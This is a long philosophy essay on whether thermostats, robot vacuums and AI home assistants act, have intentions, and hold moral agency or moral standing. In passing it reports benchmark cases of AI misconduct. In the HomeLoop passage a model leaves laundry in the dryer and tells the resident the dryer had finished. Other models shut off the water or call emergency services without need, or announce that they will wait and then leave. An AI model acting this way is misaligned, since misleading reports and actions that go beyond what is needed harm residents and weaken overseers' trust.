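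The same test can show that a guess about a goal is wrong. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of a program trained on such levels, the program ignored it and ran to the end. Getting the coin was not its reason for running there, or at least not a sufficient one. Programs trained with the coin in many places did go for it. Moving a robot vacuum's dock would similarly show whether the vacuum was heading for the dock or for the end of the hall.

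Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, provided he had no allergy. They took the change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help. In another test, they instructed it to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once he said "banana" but continued when he said "apple".

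These tests count a change in the meaning of a reply as a change of policy. By that measure, even the fixed thermostat has an intention, because it stops calling for heat if someone lights a fire that is sure to warm the room. The thermostat's rule stays the same and only the temperature changes, but this doesn't distinguish it from GPT-4, whose parameters also stayed the same while the prompt changed. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it suits a system better the more closely that system resembles a rational agent. On that view, the definition suits the vacuum better than the thermostat, but the test alone doesn't show how close the resemblance must be for a system to have intentions.

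The test can also give misleading results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or made GPT-4 give more weight to harmlessness.

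### Does the assistant's reason move it?

A home assistant that controls a robot can say that the robot went round the sock to protect the brush. It can also set out a plan and change it when someone objects. But on Davidson's account, the reason must have caused the action. A language model trained on text about socks and brushes could produce a plausible explanation whether or not it was true. People sometimes misreport their reasons too, so an occasional false answer would not disqualify the assistant, but its answers would have to be connected with what it does.

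One way to test whether a stated reason is the real one is to change what the reason mentions and see whether the behaviour changes. Pyo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, did something like this with simulated appliances that a robot could operate by pressing buttons or by sending a command over the network. Several of the models planning the robot's steps chose between the two according to whether they could read the control panel, and how long the command would take affected their choices less consistently. If one of those models gave speed as its reason for sending a command, the explanation would probably be false, however sensible it sounded.

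In another simulated home, a model's stated reason fitted its behaviour better. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a house with a robot, cameras and networked devices. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model, emptied a dryer in both of its main runs. In a further run, when it was shown the cost of each action, it left the laundry in the drum and told the resident that the dryer had finished. It described this as "the best inexpensive option". Since it had emptied the dryer when it could not see the costs, the costs may well have been its reason. However, this was a single run, and the model's choices vary from run to run.

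When a smoke alarm went off, the same model switched off the stove about half a second later, in simulated time, both when a pan was on fire and when a resident was cooking. It had not yet taken a picture, and it identified the cook only about 15 seconds later, so "because the pan was burning" could not have been a true explanation of its action in either case. "Because there might be a fire" could have been, and a cautious person might do the same.

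Astra's response to a spilled watering can is harder to justify. It photographed the tipped can but still shut off the water to the house. ElMallah and colleagues conclude that having evidence does not ensure that it guides the response. Pictures evidently mattered in other cases, because without them Astra called the emergency services for a resident who was asleep in bed. An assistant's stated reasons therefore need checking case by case, since a fluently stated reason may not be the actual cause, and one mismatch does not show that the stated reasons are never the cause.

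### Robots that announce their plans

On Bratman's account, an intention must also settle what the agent does later. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) reports a relevant experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical jobs. Language models controlled a small wheeled robot built on an iRobot base, with a camera, a map, a tray and a charging dock. One task was to deliver butter, wait until the user had taken it, then go back to charge. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot to its dock six seconds later.

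In one of the few successful runs, Claude Opus 4.1 told the user, Adam, that it would go back to the dock "once you've taken it". Ten seconds later, as it started to wait, its recorded reasoning was to "wait a brief moment and then head to the dock". That plan would have let it leave with the butter still on the tray. The scoring did not distinguish the two plans, because a model could pass either by waiting or by saying that it would wait, so even a pass is weak evidence that a model was committed to what it had announced. Models passed this task 10% of the time, and people operating the same robot passed 67% of the time.

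Some of what models write about themselves clearly does not explain their reasons. During early work on the experiment, the robot's dock broke while the battery was running down, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced pages of jokes and alarm. It diagnosed "docking anxiety" and claimed to have become conscious, but the robot could not charge because the dock was faulty. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this behavior in newer models.

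Their robot also had an accident much like the vase episode. When a model tried to warn people about some stairs, it drove the robot closer to take a picture, and the robot went over the edge. If the model intended anything, it intended to warn them. Had the robot been certain to fall whatever the model did, no other action would have become a better way to warn them, so the fall was a side effect by Ward and colleagues' definition.

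The best model completed 40% of the tasks in that experiment, compared with 95% for people. In *HomeLoop*, a year later, Astra scored 61.9%, but the tasks were different and took place in simulation, so the two scores can't be compared to measure progress. Scores remain much lower when a model controls a more complicated body. In *LIVIN* (2026), which uses digital copies of real homes, Astra completed 12.5% of long tasks when directing a humanoid robot. None of the robot controllers that Pyo and colleagues trained succeeded in any of 120 attempts, and even with perfect plans, most failures happened while the robot was moving about, picking things up or opening doors.

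These failures are poor evidence that the models lack intentions, since a learner driver who stalls at every junction still intends to reach the shops. Chai and Railton also describe current AI agents that form and evaluate plans and set their own sub-goals, although people mostly choose the final goals. Still, poor physical execution does not explain all the failures. When Pyo and colleagues simulated perfect execution, the best planning model completed only 57.3% of its plan on average.

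Frankfurt's test raises a different difficulty, because the system that plans may not be the one that guides the movement. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, while a language model can issue one every few seconds. Models did much better when they chose only a speed and direction and a separate controller moved the legs. People also walk without directing each muscle, so this division need not prevent the model from guiding the robot. One of the paper's tests comes close to Frankfurt's idea of guidance. It gradually distorts the model's commands to see whether the model detects the robot's drift and corrects for it.

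The same division makes it hard to say who intended the detour. Suppose a home assistant sends a vacuum to its dock, and the vacuum's own software steers it round the sock. The assistant may have intended the docking, but it did not choose the detour and may not have known about the sock. If the owner asks the assistant why the vacuum turned, it can check the log and answer correctly. It would then know the reason by observation, as the engineer does, whereas Anscombe's question was meant for someone who knows what she is doing without having to look it up.

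## Awareness, responsibility and moral standing

Someone who knows what she is doing without having to look is normally aware of doing it. If acting requires this kind of knowledge, a device that is aware of nothing cannot act, even if it reliably finds its dock. Some philosophers have also argued that action requires awareness because, without it, a state cannot be about anything or a goal cannot matter. Each argument has to allow for the many things people do without noticing, and for companies, which people often describe as acting although companies have no experiences of their own.

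### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe's account of intention suggests this argument:

1. Something acts only if it does something intentionally.
2. Doing something intentionally requires knowing, without observation, that one is doing it.
3. Only something aware can have that knowledge.
4. So only something aware can act.

Habits make the second premise doubtful. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that people often drive without being aware of every press of the brake or turn of the wheel. A defender of the premise can reply that the driver knew she was driving to work, and that braking was part of this. Davidson's example of a man making carbon copies is harder to answer. The man presses hard with his pen to make ten legible copies, but he cannot tell whether the tenth sheet is coming out. If he is making ten copies, he is doing it on purpose without knowing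 that he is doing it.

The third premise also needs support. A robot vacuum's controller can record the command "turn left" before the wheel sensors report any movement, so its information about the turn does not come from observation. Anscombe would hardly call this record knowledge, since the vacuum does not understand why it is turning. But a defender of the argument still has to show that such understanding requires awareness.

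A company can know what it is doing in roughly Anscombe's way. Its board knows that the company is closing a factory because the board decided to close it, and doesn't need to observe the factory to find out. However, the directors are aware, even if the company is not. Semler grants that companies have conscious members, and that a defender of the awareness requirement may say this is what makes a company an agent.

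### States that could become conscious

Searle's connection principle, proposed in 1990, holds that a state can be about something only if it is conscious or could in principle become so. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France, because she could bring the belief to mind. The fatty coating on her nerve fibres also affects how she thinks, but it is not a belief, and she could never become conscious of it as one.

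Searle's argument starts from the fact that people want things under one description and not another. Someone who has never heard of H₂O can want water without wanting H₂O. Whatever she does to get water also gets her H₂O, so her behaviour does not determine which she wants. He held that facts about her neurons do not determine it either, and that only the way things seem to her does. While her desire is unconscious, there is nothing in her head but neurons. He concluded that it is a desire for water because those neurons could produce a conscious desire for water, and that a state that could never produce a conscious desire is not a desire at all.

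As far as anyone knows, a robot vacuum has no conscious experience, so on Searle's view there is no fact about whether it wants to be on its dock or wants its sensor to read "docked". Searle has a point about such fine distinctions. Dretske's account can explain why a learned state is about cables and not ribbons, but it has trouble distinguishing between two descriptions that always apply to the same things. However, a state may not need to be that specific to be about something. A dog can want water even though its desire probably doesn't distinguish between water and H₂O.

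A patient known as D.F., who could not recognise shapes after brain damage from carbon monoxide poisoning, provides a case of unconscious guidance. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues reported that she could not turn a card to match the tilt of a slot in front of her, but when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached. Her brain registered the tilt, although she apparently could not become conscious of it. Searle could answer that this was mere mechanism, and that her conscious intention to post the card made the movement an action. That answer is consistent, but he would have to accept that states which cannot become conscious may control an action in detail.

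Sleepwalking comes closer to being behaviour without an aware agent. In 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, drove about 23 kilometres to his wife's parents' home and killed her mother. A jury acquitted him because it accepted that he had been asleep and had not acted voluntarily. The verdict fits the view that acting requires awareness but is weak evidence for it. Sleepwalkers sometimes remember fragments of experience, so Parks may not have been wholly unaware. If he was asleep, he also could not consider what he was doing, and that alone might explain the acquittal.

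The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose a housing committee will buy learning thermostats only if they are safe, affordable and legal, and it votes on each question separately. A majority could vote yes on each question even if no member believes the thermostats meet all three conditions. Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), reports List's conclusion that we can't make sense of what certain organised groups do without describing them as having beliefs and desires.

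| Voter | Safe? | Affordable? | Legal? | Buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bilal | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chris | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee, by majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The committee concludes that it should buy the thermostats, although all three members think it should not. Searle could reply that the members can become conscious of the committee's conclusion. But an engineer can also become conscious of what a vacuum's map contains, so if somebody else's awareness were enough, the vacuum would count as having beliefs too. Searle would do better to say that the committee's belief is only a manner of speaking, though he would then have to accept that much of what people say about organisations is not literally true.

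### Goals that matter to the agent

Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that Barandiaran, at a May 2026 symposium on agency, described agents as entities for whom certain outcomes matter. Clémence Bergerot, who works on reinforcement learning, proposed nearly the same condition for agency. She found rudimentary forms of it in systems that learn from reward, but noted that designers specify what those systems pursue.

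This condition supports the claim that agency requires awareness only if outcomes can matter only to something that feels. Barandiaran does not assume this, since he counts even bacteria as agents. A critic who thinks mattering requires feeling can reply that starving is bad for a bacterium only in the way rust is bad for a bicycle. Barandiaran can answer that the bacterium, unlike the bicycle, keeps rebuilding itself. The two would then disagree about whether rebuilding itself is enough for outcomes to matter to the bacterium.

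People often pursue goals without feeling anything about them at the time. A woman who locks her front door out of habit may feel nothing as she turns the key, though she would be upset if a burglar got in. Organisations seem to need even less feeling. A charity can pursue the preservation of a canal by buying lock gates long after its founder's death, even if its trustees and staff do their jobs conscientiously without caring about the canal.

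Everyone in these examples is aware of something, however, and the charity could not function without such people. The examples are strong evidence against requiring agents to be aware of each thing they do or to feel strongly about each goal. They do not settle whether something could act if neither it nor any part of it was ever aware. D.F.'s case does not help with that question, because she knew she was posting a card. An argument that a wholly unaware thing can act has to rest on an analysis of what acting requires.

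### Semler's unconscious robot

Semler offers such an analysis for a demanding kind of agent. She imagines a team of philosophers helping to build a robot that is a *moral agent*, meaning that it can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. The builders can give it any ability except consciousness. She argues that it could still have four capacities that moral agency requires:

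- *Action.* Semler argues that the beliefs, desires and intentions behind an action need not feel like anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and acts on the belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, without any accompanying experience. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and no particular feeling makes this a desire.
- *Moral concepts.* The robot would not know what pain feels like from the inside. It could still know that those in pain want it to stop, how pain changes their behaviour and that causing it is bad. Semler compares people who think about somebody else's pain without feeling it.
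- *Responsiveness to moral reasons.* Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander, or a longer way that would injure nobody. He must notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against the short way, and be able to change his route because of it. Semler argues that feelings help people do this but are not the only means.
- *Moral understanding.* The robot would have to follow an explanation of why something is wrong, give one in its own words and apply it to similar cases. These are abilities to reason, and Semler finds nothing in them that requires experience.

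The examples of belief and desire are weaker evidence than they seem. Kaitlyn is conscious and could call her belief about Switzerland to mind, so Searle would accept that she has it. Her case shows that a belief can be unfelt at a given moment, but not that a being without any experience could have one. Semler has better support in the leading theories of belief, which define it by what it represents, what it causes or what it helps to predict, without mentioning experience. Anyone who already accepts one of those theories has good reason to accept her conclusion about action, but Searle rejects them all.

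Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms can be neither autonomous nor accountable because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel. She thinks people can understand kinds of pain they have not felt, but only if they have some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler replies that people can learn little about other kinds of suffering from their own limited experience. Someone who has felt ordinary sadness does not thereby know what depression is like, and nobody can imagine how an octopus suffers, yet people can understand why both matter. This reply weakens Véliz's claim but does not refute it, since a person who has felt pain may understand an octopus's pain better than something that has never felt anything. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, but claims to have at least shifted the burden of proof.

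The philosopher Kenneth Himma argues in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel states like pride and shame. Semler grants that praising the robot to make it happy would be pointless, but she holds that it could still deserve praise for helping a stranger because helping was right.

If she is correct, a lack of awareness does not by itself disqualify a device. It would still need the four capacities, which the household devices mostly lack. A thermostat that lets the house cool to 12 °C while a newborn sleeps upstairs has no concept of harm and cannot register the baby as a reason to keep the heating on. A vacuum might have a rule to stay 30 centimetres from anything its camera classifies as a pet, and so take the long way round a sleeping dog, much as Aleks does for the bystander.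 But it would take the same route if its engineers had written the rule because dog hair clogs the brush, so the dog's pain plays no part in what it does. Semler says her argument leaves animals, young children, cash machines and simple chatbots outside moral agency, and the thermostats and the vacuum belong there too.

A home assistant is harder to dismiss, because it can explain why a cold room is dangerous for a newborn and apply the explanation to an elderly visitor. But Semler argues in her thesis that existing AI systems lack mental states and have only minimal moral competence. She writes that when ChatGPT invents a fact, the way it predicts text and the quality of its training data explain the error better than a false belief would. She submitted the thesis in January 2025 and discussed models such as GPT-4, so her argument needs checking against later assistants. Her main requirement,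 that ascribed beliefs be stable enough to explain behaviour, applies to all of them.

None of this rules out that the vacuum acts in a more basic sense. Semler says that toddlers are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts, but that they still act.

### Accountable without being responsible

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set a much lower standard. They count something as an agent if it meets three conditions:

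- *Interactivity.* It responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy.* It can change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability.* It can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a system meets the three conditions depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. To its owner, a learning thermostat responds to the dial, lowers the temperature at eleven with nobody nearby, and gradually adjusts that time, so it meets all three. A fixed thermostat meets only the condition of interactivity.

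Floridi and Sanders then define morality as a threshold on what the observer can measure. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is that the nursery must never fall below 16 °C, a learning thermostat that lets it reach 15 °C once is evil by this definition, though they do not mean that it is wicked or deserves blame. They separate being *accountable*, which means being the source of a good or bad action, from being *responsible*, which they take to require mental states. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing walker is the source of a good action, even though the search is a game to the dog. When an artificial agent does harm, people can correct, disconnect or delete it without asking whether it meant to.

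The distinction is useful for deciding what to repair. If one thermostat on a network keeps letting the nursery get cold, somebody needs to identify it, whoever is to blame. But people also trace a flood to a cracked pipe and replace it without calling the pipe a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders could reply that the pipe is neither autonomous nor adaptable. Autonomy and adaptability affect how to make the repair, since resetting a learned schedule differs from replacing a part, but they don't obviously turn a fault into a moral failing.

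*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) answers Floridi and Sanders by comparing the user's view of a system with the designer's. In its model, a table of rules controls the agent, which may or may not be able to modify the table. A user who cannot see the table may take the agent for an independent actor, but the designer can see that an agent with a fixed table does only what the table specifies. The paper concludes that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility. It holds that the designer keeps a strong responsibility even for an agent that can rewrite its whole table.

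A learning thermostat lies between these cases, because it can alter its schedule but not the rule by which it learns. Its designers could not have predicted that one family's schedule would let the nursery cool to 15 °C, but they chose whether users' corrections could push the temperature that low, and they could have set a limit. Somebody who chose 15 °C every night for a month and then moved a baby into the room also bears some responsibility. The thermostat cannot justify what it did, and blaming it would let a firm avoid blame for its own product. Learning makes the designers' responsibility harder to trace but does not transfer it to the device.

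### Product liability for a device that learns

European law will soon address learning products explicitly. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states that the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so two identical vacuums may fall under different rules if one went on sale in November 2026 and the other in January 2027.

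The directive makes businesses liable for damage that defective products cause to people. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In the 2022 draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, one factor in judging this was the effect of "any ability to continue to learn after deployment". Article 7 of the final version also covers the ability to acquire new features after sale. According to an explanatory passage in the directive, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

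Suppose a vacuum sold in January 2027 learns to push hard to get past obstacles, and a year later it pushes over a heater and burns its owner. The manufacturer could not escape liability merely by showing that the vacuum pushed gently when it left the factory. The vacuum was already able to learn the dangerous habit, and a court would ask whether owners were entitled to expect a limit on that ability. If the owner had ignored a warning about heaters, the court could reduce her compensation or refuse it. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*, a commercial summary, gives a general time limit of ten years from when the product went on the market, extended to 25 in exceptional cases. Because the limit doesn't run from when the device learned the habit, an owner injured by a vacuum that first behaved dangerously in its eleventh year would normally be too late to claim.

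The vacuum is not liable under these rules, but that doesn't rule out that it acts. The law can also make an owner pay for what her dog does, and a dog that bites a postman acts.

### Robust agency and moral standing

Responsibility concerns what an agent owes to others, while moral standing concerns what others owe to it. Philosophers call a being with moral standing a *moral patient*. Following Shelly Kagan, Butlin and Lappas (2025) define a moral patient in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* as a being that matters morally "in its own right, for its own sake". A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Semler's robot might be a moral agent but not a moral patient, if moral standing requires consciousness and moral agency does not.

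*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that some AI systems have a realistic chance of becoming moral patients in the near future. They might do so by becoming conscious or by becoming *robustly agentic*. The argument from agency is that robust agency might be enough for moral standing, and that certain forms of planning, reasoning and choosing might both produce robust agency and exist in AI systems soon. The paper does not claim that either premise is certain, but argues that a realistic possibility of both is enough to oblige AI companies to take inexpensive precautions.

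"Robust" requires more than pursuing a goal and adjusting to obstacles. Sebo later gave the name minimal agency to goal-directed behaviour that interacts with its surroundings and adapts to them, as Facal reports. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* sets out three levels above that, and each adds a possible reason for moral concern:

- *Intentional agency* involves acting on beliefs, desires and intentions. On one theory of welfare, a life goes better when its desires are satisfied, whether or not the one who has them feels anything. This theory can explain how publishing a dead woman's letters harms her if she wanted them burned.
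- *Reflective agency* adds attitudes towards one's own attitudes. A smoker who wishes that she did not want cigarettes has one. When someone endorses a desire on reflection, it becomes hers in a new sense, and she can also care about how others think of her.
- *Rational agency* adds the ability to judge beliefs and desires by reasons and principles. Beings that can do this can make agreements with one another, and in the tradition of Immanuel Kant they command respect as well as compassion.

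The household devices compare as follows.

| Device | Intentional | Reflective | Rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thermostat | No, except on the loosest use of "belief" | No | No |
| Learning thermostat | Very doubtful: it stores its users' preferences | No: it cannot assess what it has learned to aim at | No |
| Mapping vacuum | Disputed: it plans with a map and pursues its dock | No: it has no attitude towards wanting to dock | No |
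| Home assistant | Disputed: it plans and may keep a memory | Doubtful: it can describe its goals, perhaps inaccurately | Doubtful: it can discuss principles, which need not guide it |

Long and colleagues link planning, memory and learning with intentional agency, so the mapping vacuum has modest versions of the relevant abilities. They say these abilities raise the probability of robust agency but may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Voyager, a language-model program that plays the video game Minecraft, sets its own goals, writes code to reach them and keeps a library of the skills that worked. Long and colleagues consider such programs a significant step towards robust agency but do not claim that the programs have it. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini go further, arguing that the technology to create AI systems with wellbeing already exists.

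Treating the vacuum as a moral patient would have drawbacks. Long and colleagues warn that concern for machines that are merely objects could divert resources from people and animals who need them. They also warn against dismissing machines that do matter, pointing out that people who profit from using animals have tended to deny that animals matter. Together, these risks are a reason to look for evidence of particular abilities instead of relying on how appealing a device seems, though they don't show which systems have moral standing.

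People who hold that moral standing requires sentience can answer the argument from agency directly. If an owner switches off her vacuum halfway to its dock, she may frustrate a desire, in a thin sense, but nobody feels the frustration, so nobody is worse off. The dead woman's letters do not show otherwise, since she was once conscious and cared about them. Long and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers think satisfied desires matter only for conscious beings, and that Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard now base moral standing on sentience. Someone who believes that unfelt desires do count can ask why feeling should be necessary, given that people want many things besides feelings. That is a fair question about people, but people are conscious, so their example gives little independent reason to extend concern to something that has never felt anything.

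Agency could matter even to those who think moral standing requires sentience. Butlin and Lappas suggest that a conscious state may feel good or bad because it evaluates something. Agents tend to evaluate their options, so a conscious AI agent would probably be sentient. A vacuum that has learned the value of docking ranks its options in a simple way, but on this account the ranking could feel good or bad only if the vacuum were conscious.

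## Whether "acts" is said of devices literally, by analogy or as metaphor

A robot vacuum that has learned the value of docking ranks its options, and its owner may say that it prefers the dock to the corner. Two people can agree about everything the machine does, and that it feels nothing, yet disagree about what "prefers" means here. One thinks the word means exactly what it means when applied to a person, and the other thinks it is a figure of speech. Medieval philosophers worked out several positions between these two, partly to understand what people could mean by calling God "good" or "wise".

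### From one meaning to metaphor

Aristotle's *Categories* opens by separating words that keep one meaning from words that do not. His medieval readers added words with different but related meanings, which they called analogical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Analogy*. Their distinctions give five ways to understand "acts":

- *One meaning throughout.* "Animal" means the same of a human being and of an ox. On this reading, a vacuum acts in just the sense in which its owner does.
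- *Unrelated meanings.* The Latin word for "dog" also named a sea creature and a constellation. "Acts" would then have no more in common between people and vacuums than "bat" has between cricket and zoology.
- *Analogy of attribution.* A dog has health. Medicine is "healthy" only because it causes health in the dog, and urine only because it is a sign of it.
- *Analogy of proportion.* A spring is the "principle", or origin, of a river, and a point is the principle of a line. The spring and the point are quite different things, but each stands in a similar relation to something else. In the same way, a set point is to a thermostat as a purpose is to a person.
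- *Metaphor.* A meadow in flower "smiles", though the word does not properly apply to it.

Thomas Aquinas argued that if "good" meant something unrelated when said of God, people could say nothing intelligible about him. Similarly, if "acts" meant something unrelated when said of a robot vacuum, nobody could reason from what people do to what the machine will do. But owners reason this way successfully whenever they clear a doorway for it.

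It is harder to tell whether the meaning is the same or only related. John Duns Scotus, a philosopher of the generation after Aquinas, held that a word has a single meaning if affirming and denying it of the same thing produces a contradiction. Someone can sensibly say of a robot vacuum, "It wants to recharge, though of course it doesn't want anything," but not "It avoided the stairs, though of course it didn't avoid them."

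Scotus also argued that someone who is certain that a thing exists, but unsure which of two kinds it is, must have a concept of being that covers both. A woman who hears brushes on the bedroom carpet can likewise be certain that something is cleaning the room but unsure whether it is her husband or the robot. If the noise stops short of the corner, she may think her husband has decided to leave the corner. When she finds that it was the robot, she might take back "decided" but would not take back "cleaning". By these tests, "avoid" and "clean" have one meaning for people and robots, while "want" and "decide" probably have more than one. "Act" is hard to classify because it covers all four verbs.

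### Two analogies, two claims

If "acts" works by attribution, explaining what it means for a vacuum to act requires mentioning a person who acts with it, just as explaining what makes food healthy requires mentioning the animal that eats it. "The vacuum cleaned the bedroom" would mean roughly that somebody got the bedroom cleaned with a vacuum. "Medical", another of Aristotle's examples, is a closer parallel than "healthy", since a procedure is medical when someone with medical skill carries it out.

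This reading suits people who trace everything a device does to its makers and users. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside, and raises the same worry about misplaced responsibility as Timaite and Castelle. At the symposium Facal reports, Marion Korosec-Serfaty drew on Aristotle's contrast between natural beings, which have their own source of purpose, and artefacts, whose purposes come from others. *AI Narrative Breakdown* concludes that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense. Someone who accepts the analogy of attribution can say instead that these systems have agency in the way that food is healthy.

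*AI Narrative Breakdown* also points out that these systems behave deterministically unless their developers add randomness. Determinism does little to distinguish them from agents, however. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) sets conditions for agency that no thermostat could meet, but leaves open whether an agent's deliberation is deterministic.

If "acts" is said of a device by analogy of proportion, it means that something in the device itself does a job like the one a purpose does in a person, whoever put it there. This kind of analogy requires no causal link between the device and the person, so it would hold even for a thermostat that nobody had made.

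The two analogies give different results for Russell and Norvig's imaginary vacuum, which tips dirt back on the floor to score more points. On the analogy of attribution, tipping it out is at most something the engineer does by accident, since nobody wanted the dirt there, much as someone might alert a burglar by turning on a light. On the analogy of proportion, it is something the vacuum does for the sake of its score.

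Analogies of proportion are easy to construct, however. A riverbed is to a river as a purpose is to a person, in that each helps to determine where something goes. Comparing something to a purpose therefore explains little unless the shared role is specified. In a thermostat, that role is to determine which temperatures count as errors, so that the device corrects them. A riverbed does not play this role, because a river that leaves its bed does not correct its course to return.

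The analogies also differ in which inferences they support. Medieval logic books warned against arguing that because everything healthy is an animal and this urine is healthy, this urine is an animal. Cardinal Cajetan, a follower of Aquinas who wrote around 1500, held that a word used by attribution cannot support such an argument, because it expresses a different concept each time. *The Semantics of Analogy* reports that he considered proportion the most proper form of analogy. He thought it could support a valid argument if the conclusion depended only on the respect in which the two things are alike.

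His rule works well for devices. We can't conclude that the vacuum must answer for the broken vase just because it acts and whatever acts must answer for what it does. Answering for something takes more than having a goal that steers one's wheels. But we can conclude that the vacuum will probably try the kitchen when its first route to the dock is blocked, because whatever pursues a goal tends to try another way. That argument relies only on the part the goal plays in steering the vacuum.

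Some medieval logicians denied that there was anything between metaphor and plain ambiguity. One reason is that a metaphor can contain a proportion too. When we say a meadow smiles, we mean that flowers are to the meadow as a smile is to a face. The comparison goes further with the vacuum, because an owner can ask what it is heading for and move the dock to check the answer, while there is no similar question about what amused the meadow. Searle would still classify the vacuum's "wanting" as as-if intentionality, and so as a metaphor like the meadow's smile.

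Adlam and colleagues call even a thermostat "agent-like" only in a "broad and metaphorical sense". Their own agents must build a model of the world, use it to work out what each option would lead to, and reliably take the best. One of their examples is someone deciding whether to walk to work when there is an 80% chance of rain. Walking scores −5 if it rains and 5 if it does not, so its expected value is

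(0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3

and she should take the bus if the bus scores higher. A mapping vacuum that compared routes by time and charge before choosing one would come close to meeting these conditions. The same theory could then make "acts" a metaphor for the thermostat and literal for the vacuum.

### Sorting the comparison

Analogies can also suggest new lines of inquiry and help justify a conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*. In *Models and Analogies in Science*, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a way to track how far an analogy holds. Gas molecules move and collide as billiard balls do, which she called the positive analogy, but they have no colour, which belongs to the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of properties that nobody has yet been able to assign to either group.

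The table sorts features of human action in this way for a learning thermostat.

| Feature of human action | In a learning thermostat | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| A goal fixes what counts as an error | The set point does this | Positive: shared |
| Results affect the next step | The room's temperature determines the next switch | Positive: shared |
| Experience changes later behaviour | Corrections change the schedule | Positive: shared |
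| The agent can justify what it did | It gives no justification | Negative: absent |
| The agent can examine its goal and reject it | It cannot assess its set point | Negative: absent |
| The agent has something to lose | A cold room costs it nothing | Negative: absent |
| The agent feels something | Nobody has found any sign of this | Negative, as far as anyone knows |
| The agent's states are about things, whatever anyone thinks | A still motion sensor may have come to lower the heat because it indicates an empty house; Dretske might accept this as enough, but Searle would not | Neutral: undecided |
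| The goal is the agent's own | It is a blend of a factory setting and a user's corrections | Neutral: undecided |
| The agent does its own learning | A server may do the calculating | Neutral: undecided |

In science, the neutral analogy is a list of things to investigate. The last row belongs on such a list, since an engineer could find out where the calculation happens. No experiment on the thermostat would settle the two rows above it, because they depend on what it takes for a state to be about something or for a goal to be one's own.

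Counting the rows would not settle the question either, because Hesse required the properties in an analogical argument to be causally connected with one another. Feedback explains why a person and a thermostat both heat a room for longer when a window is open. But a person's regret at leaving the window open depends on caring about the cold or the bill. The thermostat cares about neither, so the shared feedback is no reason to expect it to feel regret.

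### The case for taking the words literally

Biologists now write that fruit flies and plants make decisions, that neurons have preferences and that bacteria converse. In *1. The Problem*, a post about her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Figdor argues that such words are literal and refer to the same capacities in them as in people. She compares the change to how the periodic table replaced everyday criteria for naming substances with a scientific classification.

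Literalism is a claim about meaning, so a literal sentence can still be false. Figdor uses vision as her model in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*. People learn what seeing is from their own case, but nobody treats human eyes as the standard, and a mantis shrimp really sees even though its eyes are very different. Aquinas similarly distinguished how people learn a word from the standard for applying it. He thought that people learn "good" from creatures, although goodness belongs first to God.

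Much of her evidence comes from mathematical models that scientists have extended from one species to another. One, the drift-diffusion model, describes a decision as noisy evidence that builds up until it reaches one of two thresholds. It fits fruit flies as well as people, and a robot vacuum could fit a simple version of it. Suppose the robot adds a point for each camera reading that looks like a sock and subtracts one for each that looks like carpet. It swerves when the total reaches 3 and drives on when it reaches −3. If the readings are sock, sock, carpet, sock, sock, the total runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, and the robot swerves after the fifth reading.

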